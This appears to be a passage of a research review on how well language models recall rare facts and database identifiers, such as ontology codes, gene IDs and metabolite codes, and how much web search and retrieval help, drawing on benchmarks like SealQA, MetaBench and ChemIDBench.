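Retrieval raised the three Qwen models' scores by more points on the 2021 batch than on the 2025 batch, and raised Llama's by about the same on both. For each Qwen model, it fixed a smaller share of wrong answers on the 2025 batch. The researchers conclude that retrieval gave a much larger advantage on the 2025 batch, but this is true only of the ratio between scores with and without retrieval.

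The researchers suggest that search indexes contain little about new entities. On the 2025 batch, the larger models did worse on single-fact questions (18.8%) than on questions with several clues (21.0%), perhaps because extra clues help a search engine find the right page. The researchers acknowledge that the two batches may also differ in difficulty by chance. Coverage is the more likely cause, because search fixed wrong answers about Kale's well-documented recent changes at least as often as wrong answers about older facts.

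### Conflicting and unhelpful pages

In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for which Google returns conflicting or useless results. They revised each question until several models failed it repeatedly. The table shows accuracy on the 254 Seal-Hard questions.

| Model | Source of search results | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Google results pasted into the prompt | 22.4% | 11.0% |
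| GPT-4.1 mini | ChatGPT's own search | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | ChatGPT's own search | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | ChatGPT's own search | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's own search | 37.8% | 63.8% |

With search, DeepSeek-R1 got wrong at least half of the questions it had answered correctly without it. The loss was greatest on the questions it answered best from memory, those whose answers last changed before 2024, where its accuracy fell from 35.6% to 14.8%. On questions about 2025, its accuracy rose from 0% to 5.4%. Pasting search results into a prompt is also a crude method. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% that way, slightly worse than with no search, whereas ChatGPT's search raised its score. The GPT-5 models did much better, but Pham and colleagues tested them after publishing the questions, so the models may have found the answers online.

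Bad search results account for only part of the difficulty. Even when the researchers gave the models only the page with the answer, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% of the questions right and DeepSeek-R1 got 49.2%. Five researchers who could use Google freely averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions.

SealQA has no matching set of questions with clean results, so it can't measure how much the misleading pages lower accuracy. It labels each question's results as conflicting or unhelpful, and Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful results do more harm. The evidence for that is thin, since DeepSeek-R1 lost 11 points on the conflicting questions and 12 on the unhelpful ones.

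*LiveBrowseComp* includes a more direct test that changes only the pages. The researchers put the documents for a set of BrowseComp questions in a searchable collection and removed every document that supported a right answer, leaving irrelevant and deceptively similar ones. The six models averaged 26.1% closed-book and 6.2% with this search tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. A model could keep an answer it remembers even if it finds no support for it, but these models usually didn't. Some may have concluded that the answer was not available, which is reasonable after a failed search but counts as wrong, so the drop doesn't show how often similar pages led them to a false answer.

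### News questions in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about same-day BBC reports from February 9 to 22, 2026. The 2,100 questions were in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and each had five options. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 95.6%, and GPT-5 got 85.0%. On one day in April, the researchers also asked questions without options, and average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

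Turning off web search lowered the chatbots' accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. They still got 51% to 61% right, partly because a random guess is right one time in five and partly because much news concerns familiar people and places.

Accuracy was 79.3% on Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. Models did about equally well in Hindi and English without search, but search helped less in Hindi. It added 15 points for GPT-5 in Hindi, compared with 31 in English. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. According to one BBC Hindi article, Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models answered from English sources that gave 10% to 12%.

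These groups differ in more than language. BBC Hindi ran more local, transport and education stories, which were harder for the chatbots in every language. All the queries came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages.

Suzgun and colleagues had three models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had found no adequate source, and in 32.7% it had answered from a related source that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. All three models agreed on just over half the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. The second category also includes some defensible answers, because the answer key always followed the BBC article. For example, the key put the border between India and Bangladesh at the article's 2,500 miles, while the standard figure is 4,096 kilometres, about 2,545 miles.

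### False premises

In a harder version of the news test, the researchers changed one detail in each English question so that it assumed something false. For example, one article described the nine people who died in an avalanche, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. One answer option repeated the description of the victims, and a sixth option allowed the chatbot to say there wasn't enough information.

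Four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions. On the questions altered to include a false premise, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%. Noticing the false premise didn't guarantee a right answer. Claude identified 78% of the false premises and Grok only 59%, but Grok found the correct facts more often. The test had 100 questions per model. It had no run without search, so it can't show whether search made the chatbots more or less likely to accept false premises.

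In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Half of their 1,188 questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", had no valid answer. On the false-premise questions, the models declined to answer 69.6% of the time without search and 60.7% with it. On similar questions that did have an answer, search raised accuracy from 50.8% to 65.3%.

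More than half of the drop in how often models declined to answer came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 83.4% to 33.7%. The average for the other eight fell by about 4 points. Search seems to make most models slightly more willing to accept a false premise, but not nearly enough to explain GPT-5's 19%. Xie and colleagues also found that models declined more often when the search results included a page explaining why the question had no answer.

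### Finding pages about rare facts

Search can fix fewer errors on rare facts if those facts are harder to find. There are signs of this in PopQA, where the retrieved paragraph contained the answer for about 63% of the questions that davinci-003 could answer from memory, but for only 31% of those it couldn't. Some of the difference may come from easy answers, such as the name of a country, that many paragraphs mention.

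A search can miss the right page even when one exists. All the entities in Pengpun and colleagues' test have an English Wikipedia article, but in 72% of the best model's remaining errors, the search never returned the right one. For example, the Indonesian mention "Kinabalu" referred to an electoral district in Malaysia. The search ranked the city of Kota Kinabalu first and the district ninth, and the model chose the city. With search, the model was wrong on 31.1% of the entities that were rare on at least one measure and on 8.4% of the others.

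In other cases the page isn't in the collection. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about pictures using retrieved text. The system answered 74.3% of questions correctly for entities with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. Among 1,200 failures, the entity was missing from the collection in 26% and present but not retrieved in 12%. The paper doesn't give each group's score without retrieval, so some of the gap may reflect weaker memory of the less-viewed entities. Pandey's collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and no retrieval method found the answer to any of 500 PopQA questions.

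The type of search also matters. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) summarises research finding that semantic retrievers, which learn from examples, work best on the common entities they saw in training. Mallen and colleagues likewise found that keyword search did better on the least popular subjects, though not overall. Pengpun and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their queries were often in a different script from the English articles, leaving few words to match.

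Better retrieval narrows the gap between popular and rare subjects but doesn't close it. In *ADAM* (2025), a set of biographical questions, GPT-4 without retrieval scored about 65% on little-known people and more than 90% on famous ones. With retrieval, most scores for commercial models rose above 95%, but some gap remained.

Live search also has trouble with obscure details, even though the web is much larger than these collections. In the BBC test, when a chatbot found no adequate source, the question was usually about a local matter, such as an incident in a single village.

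Search can fix a smaller share of errors on rare facts and still produce a larger gain, because there are more errors to fix. If search in Pengpun and colleagues' test fixed half of the thinking model's wrong answers across all items, the gain of 3.8 points implies that it broke about 5% of the right ones. If the break rate was the same on the entities with the fewest language editions, the gain of 18.8 points, about five times as large, implies that search fixed only 38% of the wrong answers there. Pengpun and colleagues don't report how individual answers changed, so the actual rates could be different.

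## Tests of recalling identifiers and names from memory

Language models are much worse at recalling codes than at recalling ordinary facts. Without search, GPT-4o answered 38% of the deliberately hard SimpleQA questions. But Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, found that it could give the code for only 8.8% of the terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). An ontology is a curated list of a field's concepts, each with a standard name and usually an opaque identifier. The HPO covers the signs and symptoms of disease, and its code for tremor is HP:0001337. A model that gives the right code has almost certainly stored it.

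### How often a name and its code appear together

Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, gave four models the names of concepts and asked for their codes. The test covered all 42,854 terms of the Gene Ontology (GO), which describes what gene products do, and 15,543 anatomical terms from the Uberon ontology. It also included 11,494 of the shorter codes in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and 30,000 Wikidata entries of varying popularity. An answer counted as correct only if the whole code was right.

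| Codes | Pythia, 12 billion weights | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Gene Ontology | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Uberon | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Wikidata | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

To find out why models remember some codes and not others, the researchers searched Google for pages that contain both a concept's name and its code. They sorted the GO and ICD-10 concepts into 50 groups by the number of pages found. Across the groups, the rank correlation between page count and accuracy was 0.85 to 0.99 for GO and 0.69 to 0.93 for ICD-10, depending on the model. GPT-4 got every code right in some of the most common GO groups, and GPT-3.5 got none right in the rarest.

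Averaging within groups makes these correlations look stronger than they would be for single codes. Bombieri and colleagues also report that page counts "Granger-cause" accuracy, but that test is for time series, and groups of codes have no time order, so it adds little to the correlations.

The low scores on Wikidata codes show that how often a code appears with a name matters more than how famous the name is. Many Wikidata entries describe famous people and places, but web pages seldom print the code next to the name, so a model can know a great deal about a famous person and have had almost no chance to learn the code.

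The pattern also suggests that the models learned codes from ordinary text rather than from the ontologies' own files. A file lists every pair once, so a model that had learned from it would recall rare codes about as well as common ones. Pythia is a useful check because its developers disclosed its training text, which included papers from the biomedical database PubMed. Of the 15,543 Uberon codes, 15,494 do not appear in PubMed, and Pythia got all 15,543 wrong.

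The ICD-10 result is harder to interpret. The codes were the most common on the web, but they are also partly ordered, because the first letter marks a broad group of diseases (e.g. I for diseases of the circulatory system). A model that knows the system can guess part of the code, so the 37.5% may reflect both more exposure and easier guessing.

### Familiar names with unfamiliar codes

Hier and colleagues measured exposure to the name and exposure to the code separately. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights, for the codes of all 18,988 HPO terms and of 4,023 GO terms for parts of the cell. They then tested nine possible predictors of a right answer:

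- how often the name appears in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers
- how often the code appears there
- how many times curators have used the term to describe a disease or protein
- whether curators have ever used it
- the length of the name
- whether the code's digits start with 000
- how varied the code's characters are
- how deep the term sits in the ontology's hierarchy
- whether it has any narrower terms below it

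Measures of how often people use a code best predicted success overall. The length of the name and the term's place in the hierarchy mattered little. Digits starting with 000 predicted success in HPO but hardly at all in GO.

The averages for the two vocabularies make the same point more simply.

| | HPO | GO, parts of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Mean appearances of the name | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Mean appearances of the code | 1.1 | 9.9 |
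| Accuracy, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Accuracy, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |

HPO names appear nearly eight times as often in the literature as the GO names, but HPO codes appear only one-ninth as often as GO codes. For example, doctors often write "tremor" but almost never its code, HP:0001337. Both models did about half as well on HPO as on GO. Curators had never used 40% of HPO terms and 54% of the terms in this part of GO, and only 0.3% and 0.4% of the answers for those terms were right.

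Hier and colleagues combined the nine predictors in a formula that correctly classified 95% of GPT-4o's HPO answers as right or wrong, but always predicting a wrong answer would have been correct 91% of the time. The formula was good at ranking terms by how likely GPT-4o was to answer correctly, but it identified only 48% of the codes that GPT-4o got right. The nine predictors therefore leave out some of the factors that determine whether a model stores a particular code.

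### Training a model on the missing pairs

If models fail because they have rarely seen a code next to its name, showing them the pair repeatedly should help. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. For each vocabulary, they trained the model on 600 pairs, showing it each pair 100 times, 20 times in each of five phrasings. They then tested it on those pairs and on 600 others they had held back.

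Human genes allowed a comparison between an opaque code and a lexical one for the same thing, because HGNC, the committee that names human genes, gives each gene both a number and a symbol. For example, TP53 is also HGNC:11998.

| Task | GPT-4o, no extra training | Llama 3.1 8B on trained pairs, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B on withheld pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene name to symbol | 98.7% | 79.5% → 98.8% | 83.5% → 87.4% |
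| GO term to code | 33.3% | 1.0% → 43.7% | 1.6% → 1.5% |
| HPO term to code | 8.8% | 0.5% → 21.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 8.5% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 0.5% |

For opaque codes, training helped only with the pairs the model saw. Learning 600 GO codes did not help it with any others, as the theory of arbitrary facts predicts.

Training a model to give gene symbols from gene names carried over to withheld genes, though less than the paper's headline figure suggests. Pericharla and colleagues count the 8.2% of withheld genes that changed from wrong to right as generalisation, but another 4.3% changed from right to wrong, so the net gain was about 4 points. The net gain on withheld genes was 21 points in the other direction, from symbol to name. The model may have learned to work out names from symbols, or it may have already known these pairs, because gene symbols are common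 in the literature, and learned only how to answer in the expected form. The experiment can't distinguish the two.

Across the three opaque vocabularies, the same amount of training raised accuracy on the trained pairs by about 43 points for GO, 21 for HPO and 1 for HGNC numbers. Prior exposure seems to explain part of the difference. The GO codes that the model learned had appeared in PubMed Central 15.0 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for those it didn't learn. For HPO the averages were 2.5 and 0.6.

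Prior exposure can't explain everything, however. HPO codes and HGNC numbers had the same average count, 1.0, but the model learned about 17 times as many HPO codes. A few often-cited HGNC numbers probably account for their average, with the rest almost absent from the literature. Pericharla and colleagues also say they left out codes that never appear in the literature, but an average of 0.6 means some HPO codes had a count of zero.

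How much a model learns also depends on details of the training. In the preprint of the study, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) used 200 pairs for each vocabulary instead of 600. Accuracy rose by 77 points on trained GO pairs but by only 2.5 on trained HPO pairs. Gains on withheld codes were below 1 point in both versions. The small gains on trained HPO and HGNC codes don't show that the model couldn't store them. Its 8 billion weights have ample room for 600 codes, and a longer or more aggressive training run might have taught it all of them.

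Models were also worse at giving the term for a code than the code for a term. GPT-4o gave the code for 33.3% of the GO terms but the term for only 17.0% of the GO codes and 0% of the HPO codes. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that authors usually write the name before the code, so training covers only that direction. That can't be the whole reason, because Llama 3.1 8B learned only 5.7% of the GO pairs even when they trained it directly to go from code to term. The scoring may also contribute, since it requires the full official wording of a term.

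### What the wrong answers look like

Most wrong codes are real codes that belong to something else. When GPT-4 gave a wrong GO code in Bombieri and colleagues' test, the code existed 92% of the time. A random seven-digit number would be a GO code only about 0.4% of the time, so the model had learned many of the codes but not which names they go with. The share of wrong codes that existed was lower for Wikidata (85%), Uberon (84%) and ICD-10 (70%).

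GPT-4's wrong GO codes also tended to belong to terms with names similar to the correct ones. On average, the right term and the wrong one shared about a third of their combined words. For comparison, "heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share half. The models also often gave the same code for different terms. GPT-4 gave only 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 GO terms, and Pythia gave 30 for the 15,543 Uberon terms.

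Forero (2026), in *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, found the same kind of error in consumer chatbots. In January 2025, Forero gave the free versions of six chatbots a list of human gene symbols and asked for the matching IDs in Ensembl, the genome database. They got 5% right on average, the worst result of any task in the study, although all six wrote working code for drawing a graph. Most of the wrong answers were the IDs of other genes. For ACAT1, Gemini gave the ID of HNRNPD, and for ZNF267, Grok gave that of IL13. ChatGPT's ID for ANKS6 did not exist. For SPNS3, Llama replied "Not found" instead of giving an ID.

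Some codes that look invented may be out of date. DeepSeek answered one question about a mouse gene with a code that Ensembl had retired. Forero used small convenience samples and didn't count each kind of error, so the study supports a claim about "most" errors but not an exact share.

The chatbots did much better when Forero asked for the mouse equivalents of human genes. Those answers are symbols too, and a mouse gene's symbol usually has nearly the same letters as the human one.

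Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, found a similar difference between names and codes. They had ChatGPT list thousands of pairs, such as a disease and a drug, and give a name and a code for each item. Between 88% and 97% of the disease names matched the standard disease ontology, and about 80% of the gene names matched gene records. The codes were "often invalid or redundant", but the researchers don't report what share were. The comparison also favours names, because ChatGPT chose which diseases to list and a name passed if it appeared anywhere in the ontology.

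Checking that a code exists will therefore miss most of these errors. Inconsistent answers are a partial warning sign. Bombieri and colleagues asked three of their models for the same codes at 11 temperature settings, from no randomness to a lot of it, and in five languages. A model was more often right when it kept giving the same code. For GPT-3.5 on GO codes, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.95 across temperatures and 0.85 across languages. Repeating an identical question at temperature zero did not help, because the model repeated its mistake.

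### Asking about a drug by its name or its structure

A test can also put the identifier in the question instead of the answer. *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) introduces ChemIDBench, a test that changes only the label for a drug. It covers 896 approved drugs, each with a common name, a systematic chemical name and a SMILES string, which represents the molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text. Aspirin's systematic name is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, and its SMILES string is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O.

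The test covered seven open models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights, including two ChemDFM models specially trained in chemistry. Some questions required a model to remember a fact, such as the condition a drug treats. Others could be answered from the drug's structure, such as whether the molecule contains a benzene ring. The table gives accuracy on one question of each type for three of the models.

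| Model | Question | Common name | Systematic name | SMILES string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0, 14 billion weights | Condition treated | 38.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| | Benzene ring | 76.7% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Condition treated | 39.1% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| | Benzene ring | 65.5% | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | Condition treated | 43.5% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| | Benzene ring | 71.0% | 88.6% | 84.3% |

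The pattern was the same in all seven models. Unlike an opaque code, a SMILES string describes the molecule completely, but the models could hardly use it to recall what the drug is for. They seem to store such facts under the name people use when writing about the drug.

Saadi and Wang tested whether the models had failed to recognise the molecules by asking for each drug's common name. ChemDFM-v2.0 produced the right name from the SMILES string for 62 drugs. For these drugs, it gave the right condition 40.3% of the time when asked by name and 3.2% when asked by SMILES string. An easier test, in which the model chose between two names, gave a similar result for 576 drugs (42.7% and 4.0%). When the researchers added the common name to the SMILES string, accuracy on the condition rose from 2.1% to 36.3%, nearly as high as with the name alone.

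They then paired the SMILES string of one drug with the common name of another. Asked what the molecule was, ChemDFM-v2.0 repeated the wrong name 85.5% of the time, but its answers about the benzene ring still followed the structure in the SMILES string. Finally, they took the model's internal state at the end of a question that used a drug's name and copied it into the same question with the SMILES string. This restored most or all of the lost probability of the right answer, while copying the state from a different drug lowered that probability.

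These tests show that the fact was in the weights but the models didn't recall it when given the SMILES string. They don't show that a model could never do so. Saadi and Wang asked for a bare answer of at most 40 tokens, which left the models no room to write down the name before using it. Thinking recovered many stored facts in Calderon and colleagues' study, and it might do so here. It would help only with drugs the model can name, though, and in a separate check the models could name between 0.1% and 12.0% of the molecules from their SMILES strings.

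Saadi and Wang also trained a small set of extra weights to link a drug's SMILES string to the facts the model already stored under the drug's name. With these weights, ChemDFM-v2.0 recalled 0.87 facts per drug from a SMILES string, up from 0.05. But they trained a separate set for each drug, using its name, so the method works only for drugs that someone has already identified.

They repeated the test on proteins with truly opaque codes, the accession numbers of the UniProt protein database. Five models tried to name the gene from an accession such as P04637 (p53), and all five scored 0.0%. Four of them got 52% to 67% right when given the protein's name. When asked where in the cell the protein is found, the models scored 0% to 24% from the accession. Always answering with the most common location would have scored at least 27%.

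### Rarity, arbitrariness and the splitting of codes

Rarity is the best-supported explanation. The correlations hold across several vocabularies and models from different companies, and directly increasing exposure in the training experiment improved recall of the trained codes. Neither kind of study varied the number of exposures while keeping everything else fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li did that with invented biographies, and their models stored more when each fact appeared more often.

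Current models may well recall more codes than the models in these tests, which all date from 2025 or earlier, because the best models now recall far more rare facts than GPT-4 did. The gains will probably be largest for codes that authors often print beside the name. Models could still recall almost none of some other codes, such as the metabolite codes in Lu and colleagues' test.

Researchers have tested the effect of arbitrariness less cleanly. For genes that have both a symbol and a number, GPT-4o scored 98.7% on symbols and 8.5% on numbers. But the symbols appeared in PubMed Central about 9,300 times on average and the numbers once, so the gap could come from the symbols being more meaningful or far more common. Models can learn opaque codes, since GPT-4 got all of them right in some of the most common GO groups. When a model hasn't stored an arbitrary pair, though, it has no other way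 to work out the answer. The best evidence for this is the training experiment, where training on some opaque codes did not help with the withheld ones.

The third explanation is that a model writes a code as a series of tokens, or text fragments, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Both models did better on HPO codes that start with 000, and Hier and colleagues suggested that the models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, may break these codes into more predictable pieces. They did not test the idea, and none of the other studies varied how codes are split.

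There are reasons to doubt this explanation. GO codes also have seven digits, and many start with 000, but the effect was negligible for them. Both models' tokenizers cut long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so they split every seven-digit code the same way, whatever its first digits. A simpler possibility is that the ontology's curators gave low numbers to the terms they added first, which were often the most basic ones. Tremor, seizure and ataxia all have codes that start with 000.

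The form of the errors also counts against token splitting as the main cause. If models knew the codes but got a token wrong, their wrong answers would often be one or two digits away from the right ones. GPT-4's wrong GO codes were on average nearly four edits away, and most were valid codes for other terms. Researchers could test this directly by training a model on invented codes and invented symbols the same number of times, and writing half of the codes with spaces between the digits so that the tokenizer splits them differently.

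## Tests of finding identifiers with web search

A model that has not memorized a code can still look it up. Lu and colleagues found that web search raised accuracy on metabolite codes from under 1% to between 20% and 41%, depending on the model. Even the best model got most of the codes wrong, although every code is in a public database.

### The metabolite mapping test

This part of *MetaBench* has 1,000 questions about codes in three databases. KEGG organises compounds by biochemical pathway, HMDB (the Human Metabolome Database) covers compounds found in people, and ChEBI is a dictionary of small molecules. Some questions ask the model to convert a code from one database to another, such as KEGG's C07251 to HMDB's HMDB0014982. Others ask for the code that matches a name, such as C09174 in KEGG for ponalactone A. The researchers told the models to reply with only the code, turned off thinking,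 and counted an answer as right only if it matched the answer key exactly.

Without search, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest of the 25 models, at 0.87%, and GPT-5 scored 0.47%. With search, five models scored 20.3%, 27.8%, 32.9%, 38.0% and 40.9%, and GPT-5 scored highest. Lu and colleagues describe this as a 40- to 150-fold gain, but that ratio means little because the scores without search were near zero. The share of wrong answers that search corrected is more informative. It was about 41% for GPT-5, compared with 67% for GPT-5-mini on Kale's questions, which had answers near the top of Google's results.

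One question asked for the KEGG code of HMDB0004148. Eleven models without search all got it wrong, with answers such as C00092 and C02500. All five models with search gave the right code, C13691. If the models succeeded independently at the rates above, all five would get the same question right only about 3 times in 1,000, so this one was probably easier than most. HMDB's page for a compound usually lists its KEGG number, so a model that finds the page has the answer. Lu and colleagues don't report accuracy for each kind of mapping, which would have helped show where search fails.

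### Metabolites with fewer recorded facts

The compounds with the lowest HMDB numbers are the ones scientists had studied longest, and the records for these compounds contain the most facts. Lu and colleagues used the numbers to sort metabolites into five groups. They asked GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, roughly 200 multiple-choice questions on each group, without search. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of questions the model could answer from memory, assuming it guessed at random on the rest.

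| HMDB number | Average facts per metabolite | Accuracy | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 237 | 63.5% | 51% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 162 | 58.0% | 44% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 129 | 50.5% | 34% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 96 | 47.7% | 30% |
| Above 100,000 | 63 | 40.0% | 20% |

The fall from 63.5% to 40.0% is nearly five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, although some of the differences between neighbouring groups could be. Lu and colleagues suggest that the decline partly reflects gaps in what scientists know about these compounds, but there are no such gaps for codes, because every record has a code.

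The experiment shows that one model remembers less about poorly documented metabolites. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with search, so it doesn't show whether search also works less well on them. That seems likely, since a compound with few recorded facts probably appears on few web pages.

### Finding the record

The model first has to run a search. These models recalled almost no codes, so they almost certainly failed any question on which they didn't search. Kale's two models skipped the search on 13% and 22% of questions about older facts. Lu and colleagues don't say how often their models skipped it.

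The search engine must then have the record in its index. HMDB, KEGG and ChEBI contain many similar pages about compounds that few people look up, and an engine may index only some of them. This is conjecture, as nobody seems to have measured how much of these databases the main engines cover.

There is better evidence that websites block automated visitors. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used a program to visit web addresses that three models had cited. Depending on the model, between 6.6% and 17.0% of the addresses blocked the program, mostly on academic publishers' sites. In a separate check with a real browser, 99.7% of such pages opened. A model's search tool may be blocked in the same way, but the researchers didn't test this.

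A search engine may also match meaning better than exact strings. The review *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that semantic search compresses each passage into one list of numbers, which preserves the topic but can blur the exact wording. A search for one place, for example, may therefore return a different place. The review lists searches for rare entities and serial numbers among those most affected.

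*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives an example in which semantic search can link "OKC" to "Oklahoma City" but may miss that "Montegomery" is a misspelling of "Montgomery". A method that compares short runs of letters has the opposite strengths. But when semantic search could return 60 candidates, it did as well on average as the two methods combined, though it was about a point less accurate on place names given without a country or region.

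In searches of computer code, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that semantic search beat exact-string search only when the query contained no rare identifier. Once a language model had added likely identifiers to the query, exact-string search did as well as semantic search, and combining the two still beat either alone. This suggests that exact-string search should work well for a query containing HMDB0004148. None of these studies tested a web search engine on database codes, so it is still conjecture that poor string matching lowered the *MetaBench* scores.

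### Choosing among similar names

Search tools often return the more famous of two things with the same name. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, collected names that several people or things share, such as Abe Lincoln, the name of a president and of a trombonist. They wrote questions that fit only one of them, such as "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", and had four systems search Wikipedia for the right article.

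The table shows the results for questions about people. The last two columns give the share of questions where the system ranked an article about someone else with the same name above the right article.

| System | Right article first, most popular person | Right article first, less popular people | Namesake ranked higher, most popular person | Namesake ranked higher, less popular people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
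| TF-IDF (matches words) | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR (matches meaning) | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK (identifies the entity) | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg (identifies the entity) | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

All four systems did worse on the less popular people. TF-IDF isn't trained on popular examples, so its bias must come from the articles themselves. Even Bootleg, the best system, found the right article for every question about a shared name only 36.1% of the time. The systems date from 2020 or earlier and searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A web search engine that also counts links and clicks could favour the famous namesake even more, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

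Many metabolites have names nearly identical to those of closely related molecules. A salt, its parent acid and the mirror-image forms of a molecule can each have a separate record. One of the examples in *MetaBench*'s prompt is the fat TG(15:0/i-20:0/a-17:0)[rac], whose code is HMDB0102782. The name lists its three fatty-acid chains, and the letters "i" and "a" mark how two of them branch, so changing one of these letters gives the name of a different molecule.

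Even specialists can mix up such records. Lu and colleagues give 17234 as the ChEBI code for D-glucose, the form of the sugar in human blood, but 17234 is the code for glucose in general. The code for D-glucose is 17634.

Metabolite names are also ambiguous. Pham, van Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency, Inconsistency, and Ambiguity of Metabolite Names in Biochemical Databases*, studied 11 databases used to build models of metabolism. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, 1.7% of the names in HMDB belong to more than one code, compared with 13.3% in KEGG and 14.8% in ChEBI. When researchers use names to match records between two databases, 0% to 81.2% of the matches are inconsistent, depending on the pair of databases. Lu and colleagues' reference list wrongly credits the paper to Dmitry Grapov and gives the wrong year and journal, which are errors that audits of chatbots also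 look for.

Synonyms cause a different problem, because a search engine that matches words may miss the right page if the page and the question use different names. Lu and colleagues note that PubChem, a large chemical database, lists nearly 250 synonyms for the amino acid L-tryptophan. *MetaBench* doesn't measure how many errors come from synonyms, salts or mirror-image forms.

### Copying the code

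A model that has found the right code still has to copy it correctly. If it copies each character correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it copies all *N* characters correctly with probability *q*^*N*, as *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out for long lists of data. An HMDB code has 11 characters, so a model that copies 99.9% of characters correctly would copy 98.9% of codes correctly. Miscopying alone would reduce accuracy to 41% only if the model got about 8% of characters wrong.

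Current models copy far better than that. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but failed on long runs of the same letter, where they lost count and stopped too early or too late. Many database codes contain runs of zeros, but these are far shorter.

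Copying gets harder when a model has to handle many long codes at once. Hale, in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, asked Claude Haiku to group 200 items under 100 UUIDs, which are random 36-character codes that software uses to label records. The model averaged 48.5 errors over two runs with UUIDs and 6 errors with whole numbers. With 100 items and 50 codes, it did about equally well with both kinds of label. The errors include dropped codes and wrong totals as well as misspelled codes. Hale's company, Boundary, makes a tool for this kind of work.

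Each *MetaBench* question asks for only one short code, so miscopying probably caused few of the errors. A model could more easily choose the wrong code from a page that lists several than miscopy the right one.

### Outdated codes and strict answer keys

Databases retire codes, merge records and change formats. HMDB codes used to have five digits and now have seven, so an old paper may list HMDB0004148 as HMDB04148. Forero's test of chatbots found a code that Ensembl had retired. A model that searches the web may find an outdated code on an old page, and exact matching will count that answer as wrong.

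The answer key can also be out of date. Lu and colleagues took their pairs from a software package that their reference list dates to 2020, but tested models released up to August 2025. A model that found a newer, correct code on a database's own site would get no credit. Nobody has checked how often this happened.

Formatting could have the same effect. The key gives ChEBI codes as bare numbers, such as 3920 for the drug croconazole, but the database's own format is CHEBI:3920. The prompt includes an example in the bare format, which should have prevented most of these errors.

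Some questions may have several right answers. KEGG has one code, C00157, for phosphatidylcholine, a class of fats in cell membranes, while HMDB has separate codes for members of the class with different fatty-acid chains. If a question asked for the HMDB code that matches C00157, many answers would be right, but the answer key would contain only one. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they handled such cases.

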